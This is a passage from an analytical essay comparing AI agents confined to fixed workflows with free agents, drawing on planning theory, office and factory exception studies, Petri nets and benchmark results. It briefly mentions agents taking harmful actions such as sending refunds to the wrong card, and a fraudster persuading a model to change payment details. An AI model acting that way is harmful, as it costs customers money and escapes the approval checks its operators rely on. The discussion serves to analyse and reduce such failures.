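The independence assumption is doubtful because unforeseen events tend to cluster in certain cases. Suppose half of all customers have simple cases with no unforeseen events, and the other half have a 4% chance of one at every step. The average chance at the first step is still 2%, but coverage over fifty steps rises from 36% to about 56%. The effect is much smaller in short workflows, with coverage over ten steps rising by less than two points.

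Researchers have had the same difficulty measuring how agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a person, so its success rate halves with every fixed increase in task length. He later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one data release from the evaluation organisation METR, they were evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models, under assumptions the data cannot verify. In a later release, whether they were evidence against it depended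 on how METR had obtained the human task times. The figures of 82% and 36% are therefore best read as showing how quickly small risks can add up.

### When wrong actions do harm

So far, all failures count the same, but sending money to a stranger is worse than leaving a case open. Suppose a harmful action cancels out the value of $h$ successful cases. Let $m_a$ be the share of cases in which the free agent takes such an action, and let $m_s$ and $m_e$ be the confined agent's shares on covered and uncovered cases. Subtracting the harm from each success rate gives a new break-even coverage:

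$$c^* = \frac{(a-hm_a)-(e-hm_e)}{(s-hm_s)-(e-hm_e)}.$$

Take the same success rates as before, and let the free agent do harm in 5% of cases and the confined agent in 1% of covered cases. The result now depends heavily on what the workflow does with a case it does not cover:

| Successes cancelled by one harmful action | Break-even coverage if 1% of uncovered cases end in harm | Break-even coverage if 50% of uncovered cases end in harm |
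|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | 63% | 90% |
| 10 | 42% | 91% |

As the stakes rise, a workflow becomes more attractive if it stops safely on unfamiliar cases and less attractive if it forces them down the nearest available path. The refund graph belongs in the right-hand column if it closes Ana's case and records a payment she never received.

Success rates alone can hide how many failed attempts an agent makes. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that made assumptions about whatever they could not see and planned all the way to the goal with agents that planned only from what they had observed. Both could replan when the environment rejected an action. In a game where agents searched nine rooms for a coin, both kinds solved similar numbers of problems. Those that relied on assumptions made many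 more failed attempts, but when given reliable statistics about the layout, they needed about 40% fewer model calls. That saving is worthwhile in the game because a failed move does almost no harm, but it would not be if each failed attempt were a payment to the wrong card.

### When branches multiply

The obvious way to raise coverage is to add branches. Suppose the right treatment of a refund depends on ten yes/no conditions, such as whether the kettle is damaged, whether the customer paid with a voucher and whether the card is still open. These conditions can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. If the graph splits at every condition and its paths never rejoin, it needs 1,023 decision points to give each combination its own path.

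Ten decision points are enough to cover ten yes-or-no conditions if the agent can handle each condition separately and the paths then rejoin. If the kettle is damaged, for example, the agent asks for a photograph, and the case continues like any other. The graph still has 1,024 routes, but its author only has to write two short alternatives for each condition.

This no longer works if an earlier answer changes what should happen later. Payment by voucher might affect who can approve the refund, how the company returns the money and what happens if the voucher has expired. The author then has to keep the paths separate, or store the answer and check it again wherever it matters. Even if conditions interact only in pairs, ten conditions form 45 pairs that the author may have to consider.

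More branches also give the model more chances to take the wrong one. If adding branches raises coverage from 82% to 90% of cases but lowers success on covered cases from 95% to 86%, the overall success rate falls from 77.9% to 77.4%.

AI researchers argued about the limits of this approach in the late 1980s, when some proposed "universal plans" that would prescribe an action for every possible situation. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that $n$ independent yes/no sensors can distinguish $2^n$ situations. With ten sensors and a single decision about whether to act, there are $2^{1024}$ possible plans. There are far too few small circuits to represent them all, so most plans need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with $n$.

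Useful plans are not a random sample of all possible plans, which weakens this counting argument. Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", replied that real problems have structure that a compact plan can exploit. Ginsberg had offered stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a task beyond universal plans. Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described a system that solved it efficiently. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, also surveys ways to exploit structure when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them.

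Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, later proved that universal plans cannot in general be small, fast and complete at the same time, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A complete plan reaches the goal from every state where that is possible. Their proof turns logical formulas into starting states for a planning problem, so that a small, fast and complete plan would also solve a hard problem about those formulas. A plan can be complete if it gives up either small size or speed. A developer can store an enormous table that the agent can consult quickly, or a small program that slowly works out the next action when it is needed. A free agent also works out its actions as it needs them, but without a guarantee of finding the right one.

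Ginsberg accepted planning for likely contingencies, and even for "vaguely likely ones", but thought that a designer must then either let the agent replan when something else happens or accept a permanent limit on its abilities. His example was a baby who keeps moving the blocks that an adult is trying to stack. The adult might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom for a while, responses that few people would have written into a graph beforehand.

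### What planning theory adds

In planning theory, plans differ by how much they can respond to observations. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that must work without any observations. A contingent plan uses observations to choose between branches. A closed-loop policy specifies an action for every situation the agent may encounter, so it can respond at every step.

Even a single branch can be valuable. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012) studies plans with at most $k$ branch points, which are conformant plans when $k$ is zero and approach an optimal policy as $k$ grows. In one example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 10 points and opening the other gains 6, while listening loses 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Over two steps, an agent that cannot act on what it hears does best by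 only listening, which loses 2 points. With one branch, it can listen once and then open the door that seems safe, for an average gain of 2.6 points.

Finding a plan that is certain to reach the goal can be extremely difficult. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives the complexity of deciding whether such a plan exists when there may be several possible starting states:

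| What the agent can observe | Each action has one possible result | Actions can have several possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some facts | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

PSPACE allows polynomial memory and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. EXP allows exponential time, and 2-EXP allows time with an exponent that itself grows exponentially. Planning without observations is harder because one sequence of actions has to work from every state the agent might be in. With $n$ yes/no facts there are $2^n$ states, but $2^{2^n}$ sets of states that the planner may have to distinguish. Partial observation also adds branches, and the plan has to succeed in all of them.

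These are worst-case results, and many workflows have enough structure to make planning much easier. The results also assume that the planner is given every possible result of every action. If nobody has listed a closed card as a possible result of "pay", the planner will not produce a branch for it, even with unlimited computation. Better planning software can therefore help when a workflow lacks a path because there were too many known combinations to write down, but not when its author didn't know an outcome was possible.

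A complete plan written as a tree grows quickly with the number of steps. In the policy trees that Kaelbling (1998) describes, each node contains an action and has one branch for every possible observation. With two possible observations after each action, a ten-step tree has 1,023 nodes, the same number as the refund graph whose paths never rejoin. A finite-state controller needs fewer nodes because different histories can lead to the same one. It's close to a workflow graph in which the current step determines the action and the observation determines the next step. Merging histories loses nothing of value if they call for the same treatment from then on, but otherwise the controller lacks information it needs to choose later actions.

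Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, show that a controller with finite memory can solve some problems. For others, the best policy may be infinitely large. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, therefore look for the best controller of a given size. That search is also intractable in general, but it becomes much easier if the problem or the controller is further constrained.

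In theory, the best workflow can never beat the best closed-loop policy, because the policy could always imitate the workflow. But a workflow can still improve a real model's performance, because the model isn't an optimal policy. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared free agents with software that enforced four kinds of planning, including a complete plan with no replanning. Trying several candidate plans worked best on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and dividing the work into subgoals worked best on the programming tasks of SWE-bench. Some structure helped on both benchmarks, but a fixed plan was not the best kind on either.

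### Retry loops and general-purpose steps

A loop lets a small graph cover runs of any length. Rintanen gives the example of throwing a die until it shows a six. This plan succeeds with probability 1, but no fixed number of throws guarantees a six. Ten throws produce at least one six about 84% of the time, and 25 throws do so about 99% of the time.

Retries work in the same way for temporary faults. If a payment service fails 10% of the time and its failures are independent, three attempts reduce the failure rate to 0.1%. Retrying doesn't help if the card is closed, and it can charge the customer twice if the first payment went through but its confirmation was lost. Ordinary software prevents double payments by attaching the same key to every attempt, so the payment service can recognise a repeat. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent may rewrite the request on each attempt, so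 a key derived from the original request may no longer match.

Loops also weaken the guarantee that a run will end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software for loops that could repeatedly call a model or tool without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as the model's replies contained tool calls, and added each reply to a growing message history. The loop had no other way to end. Many agent frameworks provide limits on repetition, but developers can omit them or put them in the wrong place. The scan covered only loops visible in the source code, so it would have missed an agent that keeps working without making progress.

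A fixed limit restores the guarantee but leaves some cases uncovered. The refund graph might allow three payment attempts and then escalate the case to a person. By contrast, *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a free agent loop in which the model can keep trying new fixes, with no limit on the number of attempts and no procedure for escalation.

A general-purpose step raises coverage further because it can handle events that nobody listed. The refund graph could send every payment error to a step called "resolve the problem", in which the model chooses its own actions. Ginsberg discussed a similar proposal by Nils Nilsson to make "plan" one of the actions in a universal plan. Ginsberg agreed that this would avoid the problem, but observed that the universal plan would then be little more than a store of ready-made plans, with the hard cases left to the planner.

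The guarantees shrink in the same way. The graph still determines what happens before and after "resolve the problem", but within that step the only guarantees are those the tools enforce. If the model can send money during that step, an auditor can no longer rely on the graph to ensure that every payment was approved first. A safer version would let the model contact the customer and correct the payment details, but would send the case back through "decide" before any payment. This would handle both the closed card and Ana's order number. However, a fraudster could then try to persuade the model to change the card, which the original graph did not allow.

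## Exceptions in business workflow systems

Companies used fixed procedures, on paper and later in software, for decades before anyone confined a language model to one. When an exception occurred, meaning an event that the normal path did not cover, an employee usually handled it. Field studies of offices and workshops from the 1980s and 1990s record how often this happened, what the employees did and how much of the result depended on them.

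### An invoice with a missing page

In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) followed one troublesome payment in the accounting office of a large corporation. The study relied on tape recordings because people tend to make their work sound more orderly when they describe it in interviews. The office had an explicit procedure for paying suppliers. Accounting receives a copy of each purchase order, then a list of the goods that have arrived, then the supplier's invoice. A clerk matches the three documents, checks the price, quantity and tax, and prepares the payment.

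A clerk had an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order, but the purchase order was missing from the files. According to the receiving department, all eight items had arrived, but the paid invoices covered only items 3 and 8. Six items seemed to be unpaid, but the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the account. The clerk and a supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only the second page of a longer one. The tax on it was not right for item 8 alone, so the missing first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, which the company had already paid for. The supervisor told the clerk to ask the supplier for the first page and to pay for items 6 and 7.

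No workflow designer would include a branch for inferring a missing page from the sales tax. The procedure was still useful, since it kept the office from paying a reminder on sight and the two employees knew from it what a complete file should contain. Suchman concludes that office procedures describe what the work should produce, not necessarily how to do it. Employees often act first and complete the record afterwards. Suchman considers full automation of such work "neither possible nor desirable" and recommends software that helps people investigate. If software accepts only input that is already in order, people have to investigate beforehand without its help.

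A single episode can't show how common such trouble is. Fikes and Henderson (1980), two AI researchers at the same Xerox research centre, had already argued that office work often requires planning and problem solving, and so differs from executing a program. But Suchman thanks both for their help, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### A print shop that worked around its software

The accounting office's procedure left people free to solve the problem, but a workflow system can also hinder them. In *Workflow From Within and Without*, Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) observed three sites of a British printing company with more than 2,000 employees. The company had taken over a government department's print rooms, and its contract required software that recorded each job's progress as it happened.

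Operators had to enter their name and the job number at a keypad when they started a process, and the materials and waste when they finished. The software assumed that staff registered a job before they started it, that the job went through its processes one after another, and that each operator worked on one process at a time.

Skilled printers, by contrast, began regular monthly jobs before the order arrived, scanned the next few jobs while a long one was printing, and looked after each other's machines. The software could not represent any of this. It could not record a job that had no number yet. If three people shared a large job, they had to agree on who would be recorded as having done it, and the other two would look idle. An operator who took over a colleague's machine at lunch had to log in as that colleague. Recording a job of two copies took as long as recording one of 20,000,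 so the burden was heaviest for small jobs.

Staff at the London site used the software as best they could, helped by a function that let operators record work after finishing it. They worked overtime every week. In six months they cleared their in-trays within the working day only once, after the software had been down for three days. Operators at the two northern sites stopped using the keypads and wrote notes on the paperwork that travelled with each job. At the end of the day or the next morning, an administrator typed everything into the system in the form it required.

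Requiring records in a certain form was enough to disrupt the work, even though the software never stopped anyone from using a machine. The northern solution also weakens one of the usual arguments for workflows, that they leave a reliable audit trail. The government department received orderly reports, but an administrator had reconstructed them to fit the software's model. Bowers and colleagues still accept that such a system can be reasonable if the customer needs the records and the company budgets for the extra work.

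The printers could keep up their output by working outside the software, though this meant overtime. The same mismatch would cause cases to fail if the work were done by an agent confined to the software.

### A hundred people to correct the orders

*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) provides numbers that the other two studies lack. It examines how a large American electronics manufacturer prepared customers' orders for production. The company handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with about 250 pieces of information. Software worked out how the components fitted together, assigned each one to a factory and chose a shipping month. The company intended people to intervene only occasionally, but it employed 100 to check and correct the orders.

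Strong and Miller interviewed six experts, watched the work for eight days, and used company records of about 1,000 orders. They defined an exception as any case that the computers could not process correctly without a person. Eight kinds were common or time-consuming enough to study in detail. Five concerned faulty or missing information about the customer, the components, the configuration, the factory or the schedule. The others were requests for priority, later changes to an order, and failed transfers between computers. Every order needed some manual intervention. Three of the eight kinds affected 1% or 2% of orders, and the other five affected between 10% and 100%.

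That last figure is partly due to the broad definition. For example, the software chose only the month of shipment and an employee then chose the week, which a better workflow might have treated as an ordinary step. But much of the work was correcting the software's mistakes. The software that assigned factories made so many errors that employees had to check every line of every order.

About 92% of orders left this process with no remaining exceptions. The other 8%, about 8,000 a year, later caused problems in the factory or at the customer's site. Strictly speaking, the automatic path covered no orders, and the 92% measures how well people handled escalated cases. Exception handling accounted for about a quarter of the long processing times.

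Some exceptions were mistakes, such as a salesperson ordering the wrong component. Others arose because the company had opened and merged factories, but the software still assigned components by the old rules. A workflow can therefore come to handle fewer cases correctly even if no one edits it.

Conflicts within the company caused exceptions that were harder to remove. Sales staff had targets to meet, so they submitted orders before the customer had settled the details. The factory sometimes wanted to start on these orders too, if it had nothing else to build. Official policy was to accept only complete orders, fill them first come, first served, and allow no changes in the 30 days before delivery. In practice, customers could refuse a product they no longer wanted, and experienced employees knew which customers deserved priority. When the company built the official policy into its software,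 the exceptions continued but took more work, because employees had to resubmit some changed orders as new ones. A developer who writes an agent's workflow from the official rules could make the same mistake, even if they understand those rules perfectly.

Strong and Miller recommend updating the software where it no longer matches the company's rules, and keeping people for conflicts and for orders that are too rare or complicated to be worth programming. The company's standard was that an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, should cover at least 95% of orders before it went into use. A system that assigned factories for mid-range products covered about 98%. To management's displeasure, the one for large products went into use at 80% because the remaining orders were complex and often unique.

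Some of this software was useful both because it handled most cases and because it reported the ones it couldn't. The program that configured products handled 98% of orders correctly, and for the other 2% it reported why it could not finish and let a technician complete the job. The factory-assignment software didn't warn its users when it failed, so they had to inspect everything.

Experts processed one and a half times as many orders as novices, but if software takes all the simple orders, novices have little to practise on before they face the difficult ones. This harmful effect of the division of labour may take years to appear.

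The study covers one company and the software of its time, so its percentages do not transfer directly to other processes. A language model could probably do some of the checking those employees did, but it would still need access to what they knew, including the unwritten list of important customers.

### Where fixed workflows failed and where they helped

Experiences like these hurt the market for workflow software. *Using WfMS to support unstructured activities* (Mourão and Antunes, 2009) attributes the software's difficult reception in the 1990s to a clash between rigid procedures and the flexibility organisations needed. It cites *Beyond Workflow Management*, in which van der Aalst and Berens wrote that the technology often failed in practice because it was not flexible enough. Berens worked for Pallas Athena, which sold a more flexible alternative, and so had a commercial interest in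 that diagnosis.

*The effectiveness of workflow management systems* (Reijers, Vanderfeesten and van der Aalst, 2016) reports more mixed results from a long-term study of 10 Dutch organisations that planned to put 25 processes under workflow software between 2001 and 2012. The researchers looked for organisations that had already chosen their software, but only a fraction of the projects produced a fully working system. Most of those that did brought substantial improvements. To separate the effect of the software from changes in staffing or workload, the researchers combined measurements from before and after its introduction with simulations of both versions of the process.

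Reijers and colleagues also review earlier reports of success. One organisation cut the time from the arrival of a case to its completion by 70%, and a radiology department cut it by 22% to 38%. But the organisation had also replaced paper with electronic data, and the radiology department had introduced speech recognition, so a fixed order of steps may explain only part of the improvement. The review lists the print-shop study among the successes, which is hard to reconcile with the overtime in London.

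These figures also measure speed rather than capability. Routine cases moved faster when software passed them from desk to desk, but employees were still available to handle the rest. An agent confined to the same workflow, with nobody to escalate to, might be just as fast on the routine cases and fail on all the others.

Workflow systems have succeeded more clearly in software development. *Workflow Systems* (Grinter, 2000) studied configuration management software, which controls who may change each part of a program and moves the part through stages such as "checked out", "tested" and "released". One of the two companies studied made the tool and used it for its own development, and the other employed about 700 developers. The tool helped developers assemble the product from its parts, keep track of each other's changes and follow problems until they were fixed.

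The setting was more favourable than a print shop because developers' work already consisted of files on a computer, so the tool could record much of it without extra typing. Its designers had also learned to relax the rule that only one developer could change a file at a time. Early tools of this kind locked the file and made everyone else wait, while later ones let several developers work on copies and then merge the results.

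### Routine and variety in a hospital

The number of exceptions can differ greatly even between processes in the same building. Thom, Reichert and colleagues, in *Why Rigid Process Management Technology Hampers Computerized Support of Healthcare Processes?*, analysed ten process models from a German women's hospital, all related to chemotherapy. For each they counted the kinds of exception that could occur:

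| Process | Activities in the model | Kinds of exception |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laboratory test | 7 | 6 |
| Medical examination | 9 | 6 |
| Course of a chemotherapy treatment | 2, plus 3 subprocesses | 6 |
| Ordering drugs | 6 | 3 |
| Patient admission | 5 | 1 |
| Five others, including discharge and discharge letters | 4 to 8 | 0 |

The first three processes, which directly involve the patient, account for 18 of the 22 exceptions. The six that the researchers classed as not involving the patient account for the other four. This fits the idea that office work is easier to confine than clinical work. But the counts don't show how many patients were affected, and a zero may only mean that the hospital staff or the researchers didn't think of any exceptions.

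In the laboratory test, one exception can also lead to another. If the machine stops, staff restart it and repeat the analysis. If no sample is left, they need a new one from the patient. If the patient refuses, a doctor tries to persuade them. Each response is easy to draw in the workflow graph, but it can have exceptions of its own, so the graph grows with every level. In an emergency, even the order of the main steps changes, because doctors begin treatment while a relative is still answering the admission questions. Thom and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to model all sequences and exceptions of such processes in advance.

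### Five kinds of exception and 135 responses

A developer who cannot foresee every event may still be able to foresee what kind of event it will be. Programming languages have long worked this way. One handler can deal with any error in a certain class, including errors that its author never imagined. Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, in *Workflow Exception Patterns*, developed a similar scheme for workflows. From the research literature and existing products, they derived five kinds of exception, which could all occur in the refund process:

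| Kind of exception | Example from the refund process |
|---|---|
| A task fails | The payment service rejects the card |
| A deadline passes | The parcel check has taken more than a week |
| A resource is unavailable | The warehouse database is offline |
| A signal arrives from outside | The customer withdraws the request |
| The case violates a constraint | The refund is larger than the original payment |

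The response has three parts. The first deals with the task in which the exception occurred. The software can let the task continue, restart it, give it to someone else, or stop it and mark it as failed or complete. The available options depend on whether the task has started and whether someone has accepted it, and the scheme distinguishes 15 combinations. The second part deals with the rest of the work. The software can leave it alone, remove some or all of the remaining tasks in the case, or remove tasks in every case of the same process. The third part is recovery, where the software can do nothing, roll back to an earlier state, or compensate for the damage with a new action. This gives $15 \times 3 \times 3 = 135$ patterns, although not all make sense for every kind of exception.

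Suppose a customer has sent back a kettle and then decides to keep it. The message arrives while the parcel check and the payment check are both running. If the software marks the payment check as failed and lets the rest of the case continue, the parcel check will finish, but the "decide" step will wait forever for the payment result. If the software marks the payment check as complete, "decide" can run, and the model may approve a refund the customer no longer wants. Removing this work from every case would cancel other customers' refunds too.

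The sensible response is to force the payment check to fail, remove the other tasks in this case, and run a compensating task that returns the kettle. Russell and colleagues write this pattern as SFF-RCC-COM. Rolling back would be enough if the parcel had never left the customer's house and the workflow had only changed its own records.

Developers can attach a response to a single task, a group of tasks or a whole process, and the more specific response takes precedence. A developer who had not foreseen that the customer's bank might close the card could still have written a rule for the whole process, such as "if any task fails, stop the case and hand it to a person". This rule would not find another account for the customer, but it would prevent the case from closing without a payment.

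The scheme assumes that the software detects an exception immediately and identifies its type, but it would not do so if Ana's refund went to Ben's card. A general response also has to suit every event in its class, and restarting a failed task does not help when the card is closed.

Commercial software offered little exception handling when Russell and colleagues examined five workflow products and three process languages. Deadlines were the only kind of exception with broad support. Only two of the five products could respond to a failed task. The three process languages handled failed tasks better, but only if the task had already started. None of the eight could deal with an unavailable resource.

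*An exception handling framework for case management*, by Andree, Ihde and colleagues (2022), later extended the patterns to work in which an expert chooses the path during the case. In one example, pandemic rules suddenly prohibit in-person lectures for a university course. The team observed that people still had to handle such unpredictable events ad hoc, outside the system. The framework gives the expert a structured set of responses to choose from.

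### Why cancellation needs arcs that empty places

"Remove everything else in this case" is awkward to draw as an ordinary Petri net. While the two refund checks are running, each may or may not have finished, so the tokens can be in four different arrangements. An ordinary transition cannot fire if any of its input places is empty, so the developer would need a separate version of "cancel" for each arrangement. Ten parallel checks would require 1,024 versions. If a place could collect any number of tokens, no finite number of versions would be enough.

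Reset arcs solve this by emptying a place regardless of how many tokens it holds. As Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2024), in *Soundness of reset workflow nets*, define them, a transition $t$ first removes its ordinary input tokens, then empties all the places that its reset arcs point to, and finally adds its output tokens. In symbols, the new marking is

$$M' = \mathrm{Reset}_t(M - {}^\bullet t) + t^\bullet,$$

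where $\mathrm{Reset}_t$ sets the chosen places to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The refund net needs one more place and one more transition. "Receive" now also puts a token in a place called "open", and "decide" removes it. While the token is there, "cancel" can fire. It takes the token from "open", uses reset arcs to empty the four places that belong to the two checks, and puts a token in "settled", from which the case closes as usual. The new net is still sound and still has only nine reachable markings. Without the reset arcs, tokens from the checks would remain after the case closed, violating the requirement that a case finish cleanly.

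Reset arcs make it riskier to run several cases in one copy of the net. If Ana's and Ben's cases shared this net, cancelling Ana's refund would also erase Ben's checks. His token in "open" would remain, but "decide" could no longer fire for him, so his case could end only through a cancellation he had not requested. The net would still satisfy generalised soundness, because the right number of tokens can always reach the end. Blondin and colleagues give a small example of a net that is sound when it starts with one token, but when it starts with two, a reset can leave just one at the end, so a case is lost.

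### What software can still check

No algorithm can decide for every net with reset arcs whether it is sound. Researchers had known this for about fifteen years for all the usual versions of soundness except generalised soundness. Blondin and colleagues then proved that generalised soundness is also undecidable for these nets, although it is the easiest version to check in nets without resets.

They also found a property that software can decide and that lies between two undecidable ones. Every net with generalised soundness has this property, and every net with the property is sound for one case, meaning that it can always finish cleanly when it starts with one token. An algorithm that tests for the property can therefore correctly report either that a net is sound for one case or that it is unsound for some number of cases. If both are true, the algorithm may report either. The worst-case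 running time is enormous, so the result is not yet of practical use.

Most developers can avoid the problem by limiting how many tokens each place can hold. The proofs of undecidability depend on places that can collect tokens without limit. If every place has a limit, the net has finitely many markings, and software can list and test them all, with or without reset arcs. The refund net has nine markings. If the workflow lets the model ask for more photographs of the kettle, and each request adds a token, a limit of three requests keeps the list finite. The list can still be long, because 20 parallel checks, each either running or finished, have about a million combinations.

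Some useful questions remain decidable even without such a limit. An algorithm can work backwards from a marking and find all the smallest markings from which the net could reach it or a larger one. This identifies steps that can never fire. It can also check safety properties, such as whether the net can ever hold one token in "cancelled" and another in "approved". If the net can never hold both, the workflow will never pay a refund that it has already cancelled. The worst-case running time is again enormous, but a small workflow may never come near it. Researchers have also studied rules that shrink a net without changing whether it is sound, and restricted kinds of reset net, including nets without cycles.

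All these checks concern tokens, and removing a token does not undo what a step has done outside the workflow. In the extended refund net, "cancel" is possible only until "decide" fires. If a developer let customers withdraw later, while "pay" was waiting for an answer from the payment service, "cancel" could empty the place "approved", but the 40 euros might already have been sent. The workflow would need another step to recover the money, and the customer's bank could reject that payment as well.

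## Experiments on tasks whose steps are known in advance

Refunds and orders often involve exceptions, but other work follows nearly the same steps in every case. A programmer who translates old software into a newer language, for example, reads each program, writes the new version, runs it and compares the results. A workflow can cover almost every such case, so the capability cost depends mainly on how well the free and confined agents handle those cases, and confinement has a real chance of helping.

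### Translating COBOL

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two versions of a system that translates programs into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on. Both versions use the same models, prompts, tools and source programs, and differ only in whether ordinary software or the model controls the workflow. In the fixed version, software applies the model's code, validates it and runs the tests, always in the same order, and decides when to retry. In the free version, the model picks the tools and their order, chooses how to repair failures and decides when to stop. The source programs come from a standard suite of 382 and average about 1,200 lines.

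Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the translation gives the same output as the original program. The success rate is stricter, counting only runs in which the translation executes without errors and passes every test. Lwin and Kumar also translated each program repeatedly to measure how inaccurate the worst runs were. They report the 5th-percentile accuracy and the average accuracy of the worst tenth of runs.

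| Model | Control | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| | Free | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| | Free | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| | Free | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

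The fixed version's success rate is 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points lower than the free version's, but its accuracy is slightly higher. This is because the free agent fails less often but gets more test inputs wrong when it does fail. A successful run has an accuracy of 100%, so the table implies that failed runs of the fixed version were still right on 65% to 70% of test inputs, compared with 43% to 56% for the free version.

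If good tests exist, as they do here, a team can reject any translation that fails one, so the success rate is the better guide, and the free agent's is slightly higher. If the tests are incomplete, some faulty translations will go into use, and how faulty they are matters more.

The fixed version is cheaper by a factor of up to 3.5. For the more complex groups of programs, it needed about 400,000 to 700,000 tokens per successful translation, while the free version often needed 1.75 to 2.25 million. For programs that read and write sequential files, a success cost about $40 with the fixed version and more than $140 with the free one. A team could run the fixed version three times for the price of one free run and keep a translation that passes, but the benefit would be limited because the failures seem to concentrate in the same programs. If every program failed about one run in ten, the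 5th percentile would be far below the mean, but it is less than two points below.

These differences in quality are small, and Lwin and Kumar give no confidence intervals. In a separate count of 9,346 individual tests, the fixed version's translations passed 9,006 and the free version's passed 8,986, but the counts for the separate groups of programs do not add up to those totals. The safest reading is that fixing the workflow hardly changed the quality of the translations but greatly changed their price.

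### Large gains that come with expert knowledge

Other experiments found much larger effects, but they changed more than who controls the path. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on structural engineering. Asked to analyse a steel frame, for instance, the agent has to build a computer model with the right joints, members, supports and loads, validate it, run the analysis and sometimes write a report. Nine language models each attempted 50 such requests three times. They succeeded in 82.9% of runs with the full system and 22.0% with a restricted version.

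The gain does not come from confinement, because in both versions the model chooses its own actions in a loop. The full version routes each request to a skill for that type of structure and adds expert-written guidance for that type, a definition of what each stage should produce, and advice on validation. The software does refuse to analyse an invalid model, but that rule is part of the tools. Qin and colleagues say that they compared two complete configurations and did not isolate any component.

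One of their additional tests comes close to doing so. They replaced their own agent loop with OpenClaw, a general-purpose one, and kept the engineering tools the same. With the language model GLM-5.2, the success rates were:

| Agent loop | Generic guidance only | Specialised guidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| StructureClaw | 36.7% | 97.3% |
| OpenClaw | 36.7% | 96.7% |

Specialised guidance added about 60 points with either loop, while the choice of loop made a difference of less than one point. The domain-specific loop took 196 seconds per run, compared with 382 for the other loop.

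Part of the guidance may have raised agents' scores without improving their engineering. With generic guidance, agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but only 25.0% of runs matched the reference. The grader requires every joint and member to correspond one to one with the reference, although two competent engineers might divide the same beam differently. An agent that knows the house conventions will therefore score higher even if its structures are no sounder.

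In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) confined their agent to a procedure that an expert writes in advance as a program, called a blueprint. The program calls the model only at set points, for example to choose among the remaining restaurants. They tested the agent on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips of several days. A plan passes only if it meets all the traveller's requirements, such as a budget, and a set of commonsense rules, such as returning to the starting city and never eating at the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, the confined agent passed 35.56% of tasks. ATLAS, a group of cooperating agents from Google, passed 18.00%, and a single unconfined agent in the ReAct style passed 10.40%.

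Besides fixing the order of the steps, the blueprint removed restaurants already used from the options and checked minimum stays before booking. It also combined several tool calls into one and gave the model a narrower prompt at each step. Results improved where the developers had written such rules. The share of plans that satisfied every commonsense rule rose from 31.00% with ATLAS to 54.44% with the blueprint, while the share that satisfied all the traveller's explicit requirements fell from 42.00% to 38.89%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the fall to the blueprint's focus on implicit rules and say that validators for the explicit requirements would fix this.

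The paper says its results come from TravelPlanner's 1,000 test tasks, but the blueprint's 35.56% matches 64 of the 180 validation tasks. ATLAS's 18.00% fits 1,000 tasks and not 180, so the two systems may have worked on different tasks. The paper also counts only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, although about 46% of plans broke at least one such rule. The blueprint's gain is probably real, since it appeared with three language models, but its size is uncertain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blueprint led ATLAS by only 40% to 35%.

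Qiu and colleagues also ran tests in two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, where household tasks follow a few fixed patterns, the confined agent solved 97.0% of tasks, compared with 91.0% for a ReAct agent, but took slightly more steps. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the confined agent solved 56.7% of 30 tasks and the unconfined agent 43.3%. Both agents failed on plant growth and genetics, where they had to discover something that can't be written into a fixed procedure.

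### Knowing the steps and having to follow them

A free agent that does worse than a workflow may simply not know what the workflow's author knew. To find out, an experiment needs three arms: a free agent without the procedure, a free agent that has the procedure in its prompt, and a confined agent. If their success rates are $F$, $F_p$ and $C$, then

$$C - F = (F_p - F) + (C - F_p).$$

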